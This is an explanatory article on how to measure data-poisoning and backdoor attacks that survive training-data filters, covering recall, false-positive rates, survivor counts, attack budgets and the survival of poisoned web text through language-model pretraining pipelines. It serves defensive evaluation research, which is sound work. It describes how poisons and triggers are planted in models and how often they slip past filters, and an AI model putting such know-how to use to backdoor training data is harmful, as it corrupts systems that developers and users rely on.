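# How to measure data-poisoning attacks that get past filtering

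## Poisoned training data, filters and attack budgets

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers targeted software that generates signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few cases from outside the laboratory: in 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to mistrain its spam filter. Developers often take training data from the web, and Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that there is too much of it for anyone to vet properly.

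One common defence is a filter, a program that removes suspicious examples before training. Filters miss some planted examples, so to know how much protection a filter gives, an evaluator has to measure how many get past it and how they affect the model.

### From submission to test

The attacker first submits poisons, which are training examples that the attacker has added or altered. The submitted budget, *m*, is the number of poisons before any filtering. The defender then runs the filter over the mix of clean and poisoned data and discards what it flags. The poisons still in the data are the survivors, *s*. The defender trains a model on the remaining data. Finally, the evaluator gives the model test inputs and counts how often it does what the attacker wanted.

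A real defender does not know which training examples are poisoned, or whether any are. Measuring a filter requires that knowledge, so in an experiment one team acts as attacker, defender and evaluator. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of a filter for paired images and text, withheld the poison labels from the filter and used them only to score it afterwards. The team also trained matching models on the unfiltered data. With no defence, one attack, CorruptEncoder, succeeded only 0.02% of the time, so a low success rate after filtering would not have shown that the filter worked.

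Evaluators also need to measure the attack's success after training, because a filter can remove most of the poisons without making the attack less successful. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisons in an attack named ToxicTextCLIP, yet the attack's success after training went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

In a hypothetical example, a defender collects 100,000 photographs to train a classifier with ten classes. An attacker has planted 1,000 of them, so *m* = 1,000 and the other 99,000 are clean.

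### Backdoors and single targets

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually expose it. This section covers attacks that leave normal behaviour mostly intact. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker. For example, a classifier with a backdoor sorts ordinary photographs correctly but assigns any photograph containing the trigger to the attacker's target class.

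Other attackers use no trigger and want the model to misclassify one particular input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to classify one specific bag as safe, and can modify a small part of the training set but not the test image. The system appears to work correctly on other luggage.

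A backdoor attacker has to alter both the training data and the test input, but does not have to pick the input in advance. A single-target attacker alters only the training data, and the attack depends on the exact input. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate of one such attack fell from 92% to 7%.

The two kinds of attack also need different tests. An evaluator can add a trigger to thousands of test images and get thousands of results from one trained model. An attack aimed at one bag gives only one result per trained model, success or failure, so measuring a success rate requires training many models with different targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, drawing the target at random each time. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. One of the papers they re-examined had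 published results from ten randomized trials, which would give a standard error of about 16 points at the same success rate.

### False labels and correct labels

In supervised training, a poisoned example can have a false label or a true one. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes a dirty-label attack as one that takes examples from other classes and gives them the target label. A clean-label attack uses examples that already belong to the target class. The paper gives a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech" as an example of a dirty-label poison, which someone reading the data may well notice. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a dirty-label attack that changes only the labels of photographs and leaves the images unaltered.

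Attackers sometimes have to use correct labels because they don't control the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where outsiders can submit files but antivirus software assigns the labels. Attacks with correct labels can also require more poisoned data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 attack that reached 90% success with 0.145% of the data when the labels were false, but needed 1.5%, about ten times as much, when they were correct.

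Papers usually treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property, but claims that poisons are clean-label deserve checking. Schwarzschild and colleagues found supposedly clean poisons with obvious distortions, including a cat that was no longer recognizable. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and proposed common definitions for the measures used in them. Instead of a yes-or-no property, they suggest a count called human label disagreement, which compares each poison's label with the one a person would give. As printed, their formula adds 1 for each label that matches the human one, so a high value means agreement, despite the name. They concede that collecting human labels for every poison is laborious.

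### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor aimed at one class,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(\tau(x)) = y_t\right]$$

where *f* is the trained model, τ adds the trigger, *y_t* is the target class and *T* is a set of test inputs. The bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not.

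*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* restricts *T* to triggered inputs whose true class is not already the target. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has no such restriction. Suppose the invented classifier has 10,000 test photographs, 1,000 from each class. A perfect model with no backdoor would score 0% on the 9,000 photographs from outside the target class but 10% on the full set, because it correctly assigns the target class's own photographs to that class. The restricted version is better, and a paper should state which version it used.

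Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. With *V* for the set of untriggered test inputs and *y* for the true class of each,

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y) \in V}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x) = y\right]$$

Suppose the hypothetical model, trained with no filter, classifies 8,100 of the 9,000 triggered photographs as the target class and 9,400 of the 10,000 ordinary ones correctly. The attack success rate is then 90% and the clean accuracy is 94%.

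An attacker wants clean accuracy to stay high so that nobody becomes suspicious. A defender measures it to see how much the filter harms the model. TraceGuard cut the success of an attack named MP-Nav by 94 percentage points, but performance on clean inputs fell by 14.

Both measures are harder to apply to language models, because their outputs may have no correct class. Fendley and colleagues replace clean accuracy with a general clean performance metric, the average score on whatever the task requires. For attack success, they let the attacker supply a function that scores each output between 0 and 1, for instance by toxicity, and average the scores. This average is not strictly a share of cases, since a model could score 0.5 by being fully toxic half the time or moderately toxic every time. An evaluator who wants a success rate has to set in advance the score at which an output counts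 as a success.

### The filter's four outcomes

A filter either removes or keeps each example, and each example is either a poison or clean. Suppose the filter in the invented case produces these counts:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean examples | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

Poison recall, the share of poisons that the filter removes, is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of clean examples that it removes, is 4,950 / 99,000, or 5%. Precision, the share of removed examples that were poisons, is 900 / (900 + 4,950), or about 15%. The 100 poisons in the "kept" column are the survivors.

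Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table. Precision mixes the rows, so it depends on how common poisons are. Write *r* for recall, *q* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the share of poisons in the data. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + q(1-p)}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05, precision is 15% when poisons make up 1% of the data and 67% when they make up 10%. The filter is the same in both cases, and precision rises only because there are more poisons to catch. The way an experimenter assembles the test data can also raise precision by increasing the share of poisons. *Temporal Poisoning*, a 2026 paper on backdoors in spiking neural networks, reports applying its filters to a pool of 592 poisons and 3,000 clean examples, a poison share of about 16.5%, although the attack's stated rate was 10%.

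A filter can also have high precision and still miss many poisons. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, a 2025 paper that compared several filters, reports near-perfect precision for two older methods whose recall was typically 75–80%. In the invented case, that recall would leave 200 to 250 poisons in the data. Some papers, such as *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025), combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. The F1 score is convenient for ranking filters, but readers cannot work out from it how many poisons got through.

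Recent filters have high reported recall and low reported false-positive rates. *SCR* (2026) reports recall of at least 98% in every setting tested and an average false-positive rate below 2% on each of three image datasets. TraceGuard averaged 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false-positive rate over 19 attacks. But if 1% of the examples are poisoned, a filter with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate has a precision of only 33%, so it removes about two clean examples for every poisoned one.

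Recall is undefined when the data contains no poisons, so the relevant measure is the false-positive rate. SCR removed nothing from three unpoisoned datasets. TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the data in unpoisoned collections from a single source and 20% of a mixed one. A defender who ran TraceGuard on clean data as a precaution would lose that data for no benefit.

### What papers mean by a budget

An attack success rate means little without the resources that produced it. Papers fix these in several ways, often more than one at once.

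The simplest way to state an attack budget is the number of poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) states its main result this way, as 250 documents. Papers more often give the poisoned share of the data. Fendley and colleagues define the poison rate as the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples, and they use "efficiency" for the relation between that rate and the attack's results. Whether a count or a share describes an attack better is disputed, but a paper that reports a share has to specify what it is a share of. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) counts tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, instead of documents. Its script also sets the amount of poison relative to the *clean* tokens, so a setting of 10% yields a poison share of about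 9.1% in the final mixture.

Another kind of budget limits how far the attacker may change each example. For images, it is usually a cap on the change to any single pixel value. Geiping and colleagues allowed changes to 0.1% of the training images, with no pixel value moving by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the same pixel limit to four attacks, some of which had originally used much looser ones, and all four became less effective. They also found that a backdoor's success depends strongly on the size of the trigger, and they held that size constant too. Text has no good equivalent of the pixel limit. Fendley and colleagues observe that inserting the word "no" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

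*SoK* (2025), a systematic study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds that the attack budgets they use, expressed as poisoning rates, are often arbitrary and typically low. It argues that this biases results in favour of the defences.

### What the undefended success rate leaves open

Many attack papers report success with no filter in place. Fendley and colleagues' review defines seven measures (six in the abstract, which counts two kinds of stealthiness as one). Three of them concern defences, but none counts the poisons that pass a filter. Persistence is the attack success rate after someone modifies a poisoned model, for example by further training. The review's text lists defences among the possible modifications, but its formula starts from a model that has already learned from the poisons, whereas a filter removes examples before the model trains on them. Input stealthiness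 is an average score for how natural the poisoned inputs look, but the printed formula takes that average over test data, and a filter works on training data. Model stealthiness rates how innocent the finished model appears to a detector.

A reader who knows only that 1,000 poisoned examples gave 90% success can't tell how many of them would survive a filter. The model was trained on all 1,000, and the attack's success rate doesn't measure how conspicuous they were.

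The other question is what the attacker could do with a larger budget. An attacker who expects to lose 90% of the poisons to the filter can submit 10,000, and 1,000 will get through if recall stays at 90%. But recall may rise, because NIST notes that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data. The extra poisons would then make the attack easier to detect. Li and colleagues saw something similar with the BadCLIP++ attack. TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%, but at 20% it held the attack's success to 4%. This is in some tension with the complaint in *SoK* that low poisoning rates make defences look better than they are, though *SoK* covers many defences that are not filters. Whether a larger budget helps the attacker probably depends on the attack and the filter, and the only way to find out is to vary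 the budget with the filter switched on.

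## Counting the poisons that survive a filter

A filter's recall describes the poisons it removes, but the model trains on the ones it misses. If the attacker submits *m* poisons and the filter has recall *r*, the number of survivors is

$$s = m(1 - r)$$

and the survival rate is *s* / *m*, which equals 1 − *r*.

Suppose the attacker now plants 500 poisons among the defender's 100,000 photographs, and the defender switches to a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The filter removes 450 poisons and misses 50, so the survival rate is 10%. It also discards 2% of the 99,500 clean photographs, or 1,990.

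The defender may also want to know how much of the remaining data is poison. If *p* is the share before filtering and *q* is again the false-positive rate, the share afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

In the example, 50 of the 97,560 remaining photographs are poisons, so the poisons' share falls from 0.5% to about 0.051%. The share falls only because the filter's recall is higher than its false-positive rate. A filter that removed 10% of the poisons and 20% of the clean photographs would reduce the number of poisons to 450 but raise their share to 0.56%.

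Papers on backdoor defences sometimes call poison recall the "elimination rate" and the false-positive rate the "sacrifice rate". In the example these are 90% and 2%. Either rate can mislead without the other, because deleting the whole dataset gives an elimination rate of 100% and deleting nothing gives a sacrifice rate of zero.

When recall is high, a small difference in it can greatly change the proportion of poisons that survive. With 500 poisons, raising recall from 98% to 99% halves the number of survivors from 10 to 5. A paper that rounds recall to the nearest percentage point should therefore also report the number of survivors.

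The formula is exact if the recall comes from the same run of the filter, but *s* is a forecast if the recall comes from an earlier test. Even if the filter caught each poison independently with a 90% chance, anywhere from about 37 to 63 survivors would be unsurprising. In practice, the poisons in one attack often resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

Recall also depends on the amount of poison and on the attack. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) reports that a detector tested at poison rates from 0.1% to 10% had slightly lower recall at the lowest rate against four of the attacks. Changing the attack can make a much bigger difference. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) note that the developers of two filters, SCAn and SPECTRE, claimed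 nearly perfect recall with a negligible false-positive rate. Both filters rely on poisons forming a separate cluster from clean examples inside the trained model. Qi and colleagues designed attacks that weaken this separation and report that these attacks bypassed existing filters of this kind. To predict how many poisons will survive a filter, an evaluator therefore needs its recall against the specific attack.

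### Comparison with random removal

Even a defender who discards *k* of *N* examples at random removes, on average, a fraction *k* / *N* of the poisons. The filter in the example discards 2,440 photographs, or 2.44% of the data. Discarding that many at random would remove about 12 of the 500 poisons. The filter removes 450, about 37 times as many, so it clearly detects poisons better than chance.

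A 2020 test in *Witches' Brew* had a very different result. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 (4%) of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes. They compared a filter that removes outliers with random removal of the same number of images. The removal counts below are their averages over six runs, and the last column is 2,000 minus the number of poisons removed.

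| Method | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter, 10% removed | 248 | 252 | 1,752 |
| Random removal, 10% removed | 200 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Outlier filter, 20% removed | 467 | 533 | 1,533 |
| Random removal, 20% removed | 400 | 600 | 1,600 |

The random rows are needed to see how little the filter helped. About half of the images it removed at the 10% setting were poisons, but 40% of the images removed at random would have been poisons too. The filter's recall was 12.4%, against 10% for random removal. This small advantage is probably not luck, because the random count would typically vary by only about 10 poisons from run to run. Geiping and colleagues describe the filter as only marginally better than random guessing. Doubling the amount removed reduced its relative advantage, from 1.24 times as many poisons as random removal at the 10%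 setting to 1.17 times as many at the 20% setting.

The random baseline depends on which examples the filter searched. The 10% setting removed 500 images, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so the filter seems to have searched only the class that contained the poisons. If the pool had been all 50,000 training images, removing 500 at random would have caught only about 20 poisons, and a count of 248 would have looked more than twelve times better than chance. Most of that apparent advantage would have come from knowing which class to search, which a real defender usually doesn't know.

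The spiking-network study *Temporal Poisoning* also drew its pool from the target class only. The pool was 16.5% poison because the study capped the number of clean examples but kept every poison. Removing 592 examples at random would catch about 98 poisons, compared with about 59 if the pool had matched the attack's stated rate of 10%. The cap also affected one of the filters, because the study used the pool's poison share to set how many examples that filter could remove. Readers can calculate this random-removal baseline if a paper gives the size of the pool, the number of poisons in it and the number of examples removed.

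### Survival through several stages

Text from the web passes through many steps before a language model trains on it, and poison can disappear at each one. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in archived web pages with poisoned ones. They call their method HalfLife, and it multiplies three probabilities:

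$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

The vertical bar means "given". A page is injectable if the attacker can place text on it, and the text is captured if it is still there after software has converted the page to plain text. The last term covers the filters that the dataset's developers run. In this study, those are general rules on things such as document length and repetition, a check that the text is English, and a classifier that scores quality. The team also removed duplicate documents, but this did not affect survival.

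The table follows 100,000 sampled pages through the whole process, using the study's rates.

| Stage | Share of pages that pass | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes general rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English check | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

Each of the last three percentages must be a share of the pages that passed the previous stage, although the study's wording leaves this somewhat unclear. If all three were shares of the pages that entered the filters, more pages would have passed the English check than had reached it. The three percentages also multiply to 5.5%, the figure that Graf and colleagues give for survival through all three filters.

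Multiplying all five rates gives 0.13%, which matches the study's main calculation, although its introduction gives 0.15%. This calculation counts every sampled page as an attempt, including the 96.6% that had no comment section. If the submitted budget *m* includes only comments that the attacker managed to post, the survival rate is about 4%, roughly 30 times as high. Both figures are reasonable, but an evaluator has to state which attempts *m* includes.

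Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training dataset. However, the first percentage is a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of the finished dataset, which is smaller because filters have removed most of the crawl. If an attacker did target every page, the poisoned share of the finished dataset would be higher than 0.13%, so the comparison probably understates their point.

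A single stage can also stop an attack entirely. The team considered automatically placed advertisements as another way to insert poison, but found no text advertisements among more than a million ad units in the crawl. Poison placed this way therefore had effectively no chance of inclusion, regardless of later filtering.

These estimates come from one public crawl and one public set of filters, the one behind Dolma 3. AI companies may collect and filter their data differently. The 3.4% may also be too high, because some sites have protections against automated posting that aren't visible in an archived page.

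Multiplication works here because each rate describes only the pages that reached that stage. It can give the wrong count if an evaluator tests every filter separately on the full set of poisons. Suppose the defender in the running example adds another filter, which caught 80% of the original 500 poisons when tested alone. Applying that rate to the 50 survivors predicts that 10 will remain. But if both filters respond to the same visible flaw, the 50 survivors may all lack it, and the new filter may catch none of them. The evaluator should run the filters in order and count the remaining poisons.

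### Choosing clean documents for comparison

The three filters removed nearly all pages of this kind, poisoned or not, so the 5.5% survival rate for poisoned pages is weak evidence that the filters detect poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, only 7.2% of the pages survived. The elimination rate was therefore 94.5% and the sacrifice rate for similar clean pages was 92.8%, a difference the team considers insignificant. Survival also did not rise significantly when a language model rewrote the comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, which fits the idea that the comment itself had little influence on the outcome.

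The choice of clean documents can change the conclusion. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Poison Fountain, a web service that serves deliberately faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. They collected 2,000 responses and ran them through their own reproductions of public filtering pipelines. For the text, they reproduced the pipelines behind the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline training datasets. The table gives the share of documents that survived.

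| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The poisons survived FineWeb more often than raw web pages did, and C4 much more often. However, only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English, and the pipelines discard most of the others because of their language. Among the raw pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. The poisons survived FineWeb much less often than these pages did, and C4 slightly more often.

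Most Poison Fountain text also looks like technical documentation. Zhang and colleagues found that FineWeb kept 1.6% of the poisons in that style, compared with 0.3% of real documentation. One formatting rule accounted for almost all removals of Poison Fountain text, and it removed real documentation at an even higher rate. FineWeb was therefore rejecting a style of document, and the errors in the text made no apparent difference.

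The best comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To predict the share of poison in the finished dataset, the evaluator should compare the poison's survival rate with that of everything else in the crawl, including pages in other languages. Poison Fountain text survives C4's filters 3.3 times as often as an average raw page, so the filters would roughly triple its share if it started out rare. To test whether a filter recognises poison, the evaluator should compare the poisons with clean documents that match them in language and style.

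Zhang and colleagues tested code with the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. The filter passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary source files from the code-hosting site GitHub, so it removed the faulty code at almost the same rate as the real code. The test assumes that someone uploads the faulty code to public repositories, since the pipeline takes its data from there and not from web pages.

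The closest match for a poisoned document is its own clean original. Zhang and colleagues compared the two for three published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle, which targets code-completion models, and SUDO, which targets chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. One of the filters they tested is a set of rules about length, symbols and common words, first used for a language model named Gopher. It accepted the poisoned documents more often than the clean ones, by 8.3 to 10.0 percentage points for TrojanPuzzle and 0.5 to 5.3 points for SUDO. Rules of this kind penalise very short documents, and the poisoned versions tended to be longer or more fluent. The TrojanPuzzle gap is only five or six documents, because each version of the attack had 60 pairs.

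An advantage at one stage may also disappear later. When Zhang and colleagues ran the documents through complete pipelines, the survival rate of the poisoned TrojanPuzzle files was equal to that of their originals or up to 3.3 points lower. For SUDO, the poisoned files' rate ranged from 5.9 points lower than the originals' to 6.4 points higher, depending on the pipeline. An evaluator who tests only one filter could get the direction of the effect wrong.

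Researchers can rarely check such estimates against a real dataset, but Zhang and colleagues managed one small check. They used Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. It is mainly meant to waste the crawlers' time, but its nonsense text can still end up in training data. A public web archive had captured 36 of the maze's pages in two of the crawls that FineWeb draws on. In the team's reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, 3.0% of archived maze pages survived, which predicts about one survivor out of 36. The team searched more than 443 million documents in the released dataset and found one. A single page is too few to confirm the rate with any precision, but it shows that such text gets through in practice.

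### Differences between survivors and average poisons

Counting survivors treats them all as equal, but some may contribute more to the attack than others. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of poisons that each made up 1% of the training data. The attack success rate was 87.1% when they picked the poisons at random and 92.3% when they picked them for their influence on the model. They also removed poisons, either at random or in a chosen order, and found that the attack's success depended on which ones they removed as well as how many. A poison's influence came from the combination of the example and the trigger, so an evaluator can't rank examples once and reuse the ranking for every attack.

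A filter does not remove poisons at random, so the survivors may be weaker or stronger than average. Qi and colleagues discuss one reason to expect weaker survivors. A strong trigger signal helps push the model towards the attacker's class, but it may also separate the poisons from clean examples inside the model. A filter that looks for this separation would then tend to catch the most potent poisons and leave the weak ones. A filter that looks for something irrelevant to the attack, such as clumsy formatting, could leave stronger survivors if the clumsy poisons were also the ineffective ones.

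Poison Fountain gives a rough way to count surviving poisons, because not everything it serves is wrong. Human annotators checked a sample of 322 documents and found at least one defect in 68% of them. In the code, the defective share was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% afterwards, so the filter hardly changed the mix. Out of 100 code documents, about 94 would survive, and about 61 of those would contain a defect. In the text, the defective share was 69.6% before FineWeb's filters and 85.2% afterwards (95% confidence interval 67.5% to 94.1%), but only 27 documents survived, which is too few to tell whether the filters kept defective documents more often than sound ones.

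Some processing steps change documents instead of removing them, which makes it unclear what counts as a surviving poison. For example, some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison, one of which paired a trigger with an unsafe answer. After rewriting, 70.0% of these documents still contained the content of the answer, but only 6.7% still contained the trigger. A count of documents would have shown no losses. For a backdoor, it is more useful to count the documents that keep both the trigger and the answer, since the model has to learn the connection between them. Claims that one company's products are better than another's need no trigger, and 65.3% of those survived rewriting.

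Geiping and colleagues deleted a random half of their training data, clean and poisoned alike, and their attack still succeeded in all five runs on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. When they deleted 70% of the data, it succeeded 60% of the time. But random deletion leaves a representative sample of the original poisons, which a filter usually does not.

In the running example, the 50 survivors might have the same effect on the model as 50 average poisons, or as 20 or 100. To find out, an evaluator can train some models with the 50 survivors and others with 50 poisons drawn at random from the original 500, using the same clean data for both, and compare the attack success rates.

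## Choosing how strict the filter is

Most filters give every training example a suspicion score and remove the examples that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more poisons but also more clean examples, because the two groups' scores overlap. Each threshold therefore has its own recall and false-positive rate.

In the running example, the filter had 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Suppose the defender lowers the threshold until recall reaches 98%, which raises the false-positive rate to 10%.

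| Setting | Poisons removed | Survivors | Clean photographs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 | 50 | 1,990 |
| Stricter | 490 | 10 | 9,950 |

The stricter setting catches 40 more poisons but discards 7,960 more clean photographs, or 199 for each extra poison. The original setting discards about four per poison caught. This ratio usually rises as a filter gets stricter, because the filter catches the most conspicuous poisons first and the remaining ones have scores similar to those of many clean examples.

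Readers need the false-positive rate to interpret the survivor count, because discarding 98% of the photographs at random would also leave about 10 poisons, but only 2,000 photographs to train on.

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested a filter for a malware detector that keeps retraining on new files. They report in the abstract that the filter caught up to 95.6% of poisons with a "high retention rate" for legitimate data. That rate was 84.5%, so the filter discarded 15.5% of the clean data. The filter combined three models. One of them caught 94.2% of the poisons alone and, in a separate test, wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless files. Adding the other two raised the share of poisons caught by 1.4 percentage points and probably caused most of the loss of clean data.

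The harm from losing clean data also depends on which examples the filter removes. *CleanBase* (2026), a study of filtering for document collections that language models search, points out that removing a clean document may hardly matter if others contain the same information. But a filter can also remove much more of one kind of data than another. When Li and colleagues ran their TraceGuard filter on an unpoisoned mixture of four equally large sources, it removed 41% of one source and 6% of another. The overall rate of 20% doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator should also report the rate for each source.

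### Calibrating on clean data

A defender who has some clean examples can choose the false-positive rate in advance, by scoring them and setting the threshold so that only the chosen share scores above it. *IDEA* (2026), a study of backdoor detection in AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives an exact rule. With *n* clean scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

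$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. With 1,000 clean photographs and a 2% target, *k* is 981, so at most 19 of the photographs score above the threshold. If *k* is larger than *n*, the threshold is infinite and the detector flags nothing, so a 2% target needs at least 49 clean examples.

The rule keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target on average, but a particular calibration set can give a higher rate. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tested a detector of triggered prompts with the threshold set at the 95th percentile of harmless prompts' scores. The false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was 5–8%, against a target of 5%. The test used only about 100 prompts for calibration and 100 for checking, so chance could explain the difference. *IDEA* also measures the rate on separate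 clean data and reports a 95% confidence interval, which is good practice for filters too.

Calibration on very few examples is much less reliable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests a detector for backdoored adapters, which are small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour. Its threshold is just high enough to flag none of four clean adapters. This improved on an earlier threshold set by hand, which was four times as high and would have cut recall to about 80%. But a fifth clean adapter from the same population would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four and causing a false alarm. The paper acknowledges that its threshold describes only those four adapters and not clean adapters in general.

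The calibration data also have to resemble the data the filter will see. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) calibrated a detector on clean models that shared one training recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of that learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5% in their main malware detector and measured 3.2% on held-out files.

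A defender may not have any data that is certainly clean. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, argue that clean images or text may be fairly easy to get, but checking security data for tampering takes expensive expert work. Poisons in the calibration set push the threshold up. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reference photographs were poisons and scored higher than all the clean ones. With a 2% target, the threshold would fall in the middle of those 40, and the filter would miss about half of the poisons in the training data.

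Even perfect calibration fixes only the share of clean data lost. Recall stays unknown, because the procedure uses no poisons.

### Removing a fixed share

A simpler rule is to remove a fixed share of the data, such as the 5% with the highest scores. The defender knows in advance how much data will be lost, but recall can't be higher than the share removed divided by the share of poisons. In the running example, a 5% cut removes 5,000 photographs, of which at least 4,500 are clean. If poisons made up 20% of the data, the same cut could catch at most a quarter of them.

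Li and colleagues tested that case with the BadCLIP++ attack. At 20% poisoning, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with no filter and 97.6% of the time after a filter removed a fixed 5% of the data. TraceGuard, which sets the removal amount automatically, removed 20.07% of the data, including every poison, and cut the attack's success rate to 4.0%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gap is much too large to be noise. However, the 5% filter was a weak baseline, because it could remove at most a quarter of the poisons.

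A defender who removes a fixed share of the data also has to decide how to divide it among classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only the labels of 1,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In one experiment they used SPECTRE, a filter that calculates its scores separately for each class, and removed the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall. Recall was 23%, because most of the removed images were outside the class that contained nearly all the poisons. Removing the same number from that class alone gave a recall of 80%. A defender who doesn't know which class that is can remove an equal share from every class, as SPECTRE's design intends, but this also removes clean images from classes that contain no poison.

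### Matching the true share of poisons

In some experiments, the filter removes exactly as many examples as there are poisons. Recall then equals precision, since every clean example removed means one more poison left in the data. This makes filters easy to compare, but a real defender doesn't know how many poisons there are. Dey and Islam use this cutoff only to compare their results with older papers.

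Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested Trim, a defence that needs an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, on models that predict quantities such as drug doses. They poisoned three datasets at a rate of 4% and gave Trim estimates from 0% to 10%. The model's error rose when the estimate was too low, because poisons stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because Trim removed useful clean examples. They proposed searching iteratively for the right share instead of guessing it.

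Knowing how many examples to remove doesn't help if the ranking is poor. In another test by Li and colleagues, half the data were poisons from an attack named TokenSwap. A cutoff at the true share caught 50.8% of them, about the same as removing half the data at random. TraceGuard also removed half the data but caught 92.1% of the poisons. The attack succeeded 4.4% of the time after TraceGuard's filtering, compared with 20.3% after the true-share cutoff.

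The Concept-Guided Backdoor attack gave the opposite result. At 20% poisoning, TraceGuard caught 3.4% of the poisons and the attack succeeded 90.4% of the time. A cutoff set at the true share of poisons reduced the success rate to 0.01%, so the ranking was good but the adaptive procedure failed to use it. A true-share cutoff is therefore a useful diagnostic, although it isn't a defence anyone could deploy.

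### Adaptive cutoffs

An adaptive cutoff uses patterns in the data to decide how much to remove. TraceGuard ranks all the examples in five ways and counts, for each example, how many rankings place it in the top 10%. It then tries sets of different sizes from the top of one ranking. For a set containing a fraction *p* of the data, the contrast *c* is the average count inside the set minus the average count outside it. Among the sets with a contrast of at least 1, TraceGuard picks the one that maximises

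$$p\,(c - 2)$$

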